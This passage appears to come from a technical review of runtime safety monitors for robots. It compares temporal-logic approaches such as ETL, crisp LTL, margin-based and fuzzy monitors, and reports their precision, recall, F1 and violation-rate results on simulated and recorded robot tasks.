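
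ETL's propositions are either true or false, and its graded score is a margin like those of signal temporal logic, so the experiments did not use degrees of truth. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances at four moments in order are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, so "always empty" fails at the fourth moment, when the gripper has grasped an object.

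The first experiment simulated a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The researchers generated 100 drives, used 40% of them to set thresholds and tested the monitor on the rest, for which the simulator supplied the correct answers. They measured precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the monitor detects.

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with the simulator |
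|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| Entering the zone to avoid | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |

The second row matters more for safety, but its 96.5% agreement overstates how well the monitor did. The row's three figures imply that the car was in the forbidden zone in only about 7% of frames, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have agreed with the simulator about 93% of the time. They also imply that ETL wrongly placed the car in the zone in about one safe frame in thirty. One such frame is enough to fail a whole drive under the formula "always outside the zone". The row counts frames, so it does not show how many complete drives the monitor judged correctly.

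ETL can also set its thresholds by conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier, to limit missed detections. For reaching the goal, this raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, but for the zone to avoid, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. In a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, recall for the grasp fell from 0.999 to 0.883. Recall can fall because the conformal threshold is set to achieve a chosen rate of fully detected runs, here 90%, rather than the highest possible recall, so it may be stricter than an ordinary threshold that is already generous.

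The simulated arm experiments compared ETL with two methods that learn what images from successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| | Stacking | Sorting | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETL, threshold chosen for F1 | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| ETL, conformal threshold | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |
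| Density model (logpZO) | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| Clusters (PCA-kmeans) | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |

ETL's lead is modest, and it disappears when the conformal threshold is used. All the methods did poorly on the task of sorting coloured blocks. However, a temporal formula can express the order of events, which a detector of unusual images does not do by itself. In the pick-and-place task, ETL identified the correct order of grasping and placing in all 24 test runs.

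The only real-world data came from five recorded episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation recordings. ETL averaged an F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four of the five. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, averaged 0.390, but it is a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. It also scored slightly higher than ETL on the longest episode, which had four phases. ETL got the order wrong in an episode where the encoder produced nearly the same embedding for different phases, which no choice of temporal operator can separate.

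### Crisp rules and margins in robot safety

Most of this evidence on ETL concerns whether a robot completed a task. *SafeManip* (2026) addresses safety more directly, using a temporal monitor with crisp (true or false) verdicts to count violations by robot arms that learned programs control. The researchers also ran the monitor on recordings of people successfully operating the same kinds of robots, to measure how often it raises false alarms.

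| Share of checks that found a violation | Human operators | Learned programs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | 0.73% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO | 0.10% | 0.8% |

The learned programs had eight to nine times the violation rate of the human operators, slightly less than the "one-to-two order-of-magnitude gap" the paper describes. The human rate should not be zero, because the operators sometimes bumped into fixtures or put objects down hard. A person also reviewed cases the monitor had flagged and confirmed them. This is a better check on false alarms than Lamine and Kabanza made, and it would work equally well for a fuzzy monitor. But to find violations that a monitor missed, someone has to examine unflagged runs too.

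*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a verified safety monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor assesses the risk in the current state and chooses an action. The proof checker Lean has verified properties of the monitor, including that it never lets the robot continue when its policy classes the state as unsafe. The verified definitions are also the program that runs, so no separate implementation can introduce a mistake. The proofs cover the monitor's decisions, but they cannot establish that the risk assessment matches the real danger. The paper demonstrates the monitor on an assembly task and leaves temporal monitoring, numerical risk scores and tests on physical robots for later.

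*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) uses margins instead. It evaluates a requirement over a range of predicted futures and reports the lowest and highest margins. If the lowest is positive, the requirement holds in every predicted future, and if the highest is zero or negative, it holds in none. This guarantee may not hold if a person acts outside the predicted range.

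Driving systems are also difficult to monitor because the number of cars and pedestrians in view keeps changing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* cites Spatio-temporal Perception Logic, a language from 2024 whose formulas can refer to all the objects in a scene and to their positions in two or three dimensions. This affects what a requirement can describe, not whether its verdict comes in degrees.

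*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) uses ordinary LTL for robots that take their plans from a language model. People state safety constraints in everyday language, and the system checks the robot's plan against LTL versions of them. A yes-or-no verdict fits this job because the system has to decide whether to allow an action. Degrees of truth could still help to rank permitted plans.

*Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions* (2024) uses degrees of satisfaction, but for scheduling rather than safety monitoring. When someone asks a robot to do a task at a loosely specified time, their satisfaction depends on when it starts, and may be higher after 15 minutes than after 20. The researchers collected satisfaction ratings in an online study and used the resulting curves to schedule several tasks for the highest overall satisfaction. These ratings are a sounder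 basis for a membership function than a designer's guess, but they measure people's preferences rather than their risk of injury.

None of these projects ran a fuzzy LTL monitor on a learned system in everyday use. Lamine and Kabanza's robots come closest, but they followed hand-written programs. Donadello and colleagues used an assembly-line example to illustrate how fuzzy LTL might apply to collaborative robots, but they did not test it on a real line.
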